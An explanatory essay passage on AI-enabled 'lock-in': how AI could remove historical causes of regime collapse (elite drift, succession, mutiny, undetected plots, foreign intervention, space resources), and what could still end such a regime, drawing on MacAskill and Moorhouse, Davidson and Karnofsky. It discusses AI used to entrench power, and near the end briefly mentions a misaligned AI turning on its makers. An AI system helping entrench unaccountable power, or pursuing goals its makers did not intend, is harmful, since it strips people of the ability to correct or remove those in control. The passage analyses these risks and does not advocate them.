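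Later leaders of a regime often stop believing what its founders believed. Mikhail Gorbachev spent more than thirty years in the Soviet Communist Party before he led it, yet he relaxed censorship and allowed contested elections, and by the end of 1991 the Soviet Union no longer existed. A regime could guard against this by storing its original AI and asking it whether new policies fit the original aims, since computers can copy a file exactly and repair any errors. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a regime could also keep replacing its AI workers with fresh copies of one loyal model. They compare this to constitutions and scriptures, which have helped institutions last for centuries because people can copy them unchanged. A stored AI would probably be more durable than a text, because judges and priests gradually change how they interpret a text, while the AI's interpretation would stay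 the same.

The death of a ruler has ended many regimes. Oliver Cromwell ruled England as Lord Protector until he died in September 1658. His son Richard succeeded him but had little standing with the army, and lost power within nine months. The monarchy returned in 1660. An AI ruler would need no heir, and neither would a human ruler who left an AI in charge.

The Shah of Iran had oil money and one of the strongest armies in the Middle East. He left the country in January 1979 as millions protested. On February 11 his generals declared the army neutral, and his last government fell that day. A government defended by machines that obeyed every order would not fall this way, because it would not depend on generals who could refuse to fight for it.

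Regimes have also fallen to plots they failed to notice in time. In Portugal, a few hundred junior officers spent months planning a coup against a dictatorship that had lasted more than four decades. The secret police knew that officers were unhappy but did not stop them, and on April 25, 1974, the officers took power within a day. AI surveillance would make such a plot much harder to hide, especially if AI could reliably detect lies. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the same tools could protect a democracy from a coup or a terrorist attack, which would give voters a good reason to accept them.

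Finally, outsiders can remove regimes that their own people cannot. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, and their rule ended when the Vietnamese army captured Phnom Penh. No foreign army could intervene if one system governed the whole world. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe two ways the world could come under one system. One country could become stronger than all the others combined, or the major powers could agree on a world government to manage dangerous technology. The second could happen without anyone wanting to dominate others, but a mistake in the world government's constitution could last as long as a conqueror's rule.

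Space could turn a temporary lead into a permanent one. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Davidson, writing for Forethought, argues that a country with 90 percent of world output would eventually reach the limits of technology, and the others would catch up. But if it had already claimed 90 percent of the solar system's energy and materials, the others could copy all its inventions and still have only a tenth of the resources.

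All five changes would have to work together. If loss of belief, a leader's death, mutiny, an undetected plot and a foreign army each had a 1 percent chance of ending a regime in any year, the regime could expect to last about 20 years. If AI removed four of these causes, the regime could expect to last about 100 years, which is still far from permanent.

### What could still end it

The people who direct a controlling system might fight one another. In 43 BC Octavian, the future Augustus, agreed to share control of the Roman world with Mark Antony and Lepidus. Within seven years he had forced Lepidus out, and by 30 BC Antony was dead. Davidson describes a similar danger for any group that outgrows everyone else. If 51 of 100 equal partners leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to leave the 49 behind.

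AI might solve the problem for them. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss machines that would enforce an agreement indefinitely, even if every party came to regret it. Three directors who trusted one another no more than the Romans did could use such a machine to protect their shares. The public could then no longer take advantage of their quarrels, but the directors themselves would be unable to change their minds.

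A technical fault could bring down a regime that rebels could not defeat. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers because they all ran the same software. A regime that staffed its army and offices with copies of one loyal model would have the same weakness, since a trick that worked on one copy would probably work on all of them. The regime could protect itself by using several different models, but these might interpret their orders differently, which would bring back some of the disagreement that the copies were meant to prevent.

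80,000 Hours suggests that would-be rulers may also hesitate to use AI to seize power if they fear it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend, because it might turn on them too. This fear protects the public only while it lasts, and better safety research would reduce it.

Other countries might intervene before the loss of restraint became permanent. Davidson deliberately leaves military intervention out of his argument, and the LessWrong commenter accepts that a leader would fail if the rest of the world attacked it or imposed a strict embargo. MacAskill and Moorhouse think China might use force if the United States was about to gain an overwhelming military advantage. Israel did something similar in 1981, when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor before it could start operating, but Iraq then continued its weapons programme in secret. Attacking a nuclear-armed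 country's data centres would be far more dangerous, so the threat of an attack is a poor safeguard even if the attack would work.

Predictions about very long periods are weak. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky names lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his argument that this could be the most important century in history, and calls his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". For a regime to have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, its yearly risk of collapse must be below about 0.07 percent, and for a million years, below one in 1.4 million. Nobody can estimate a risk that small for a kind of government that has never existed.

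How likely the regime is to be permanent therefore depends mostly on how likely the theory is to be right. Suppose someone gives a 10 percent chance to the theory that AI can remove every cause of collapse, and otherwise expects a 1 percent risk of collapse each year. They should think the regime has about a 10 percent chance of lasting a thousand years, almost all of it from the case where the theory is right. A sceptic who gives the theory a 1 percent chance should put the figure at about 1 percent. The two would disagree much less about the first century, because even a regime with a 1 percent yearly risk has a 37 percent chance of lasting that long, and nearly everyone alive when it began would be dead by then.
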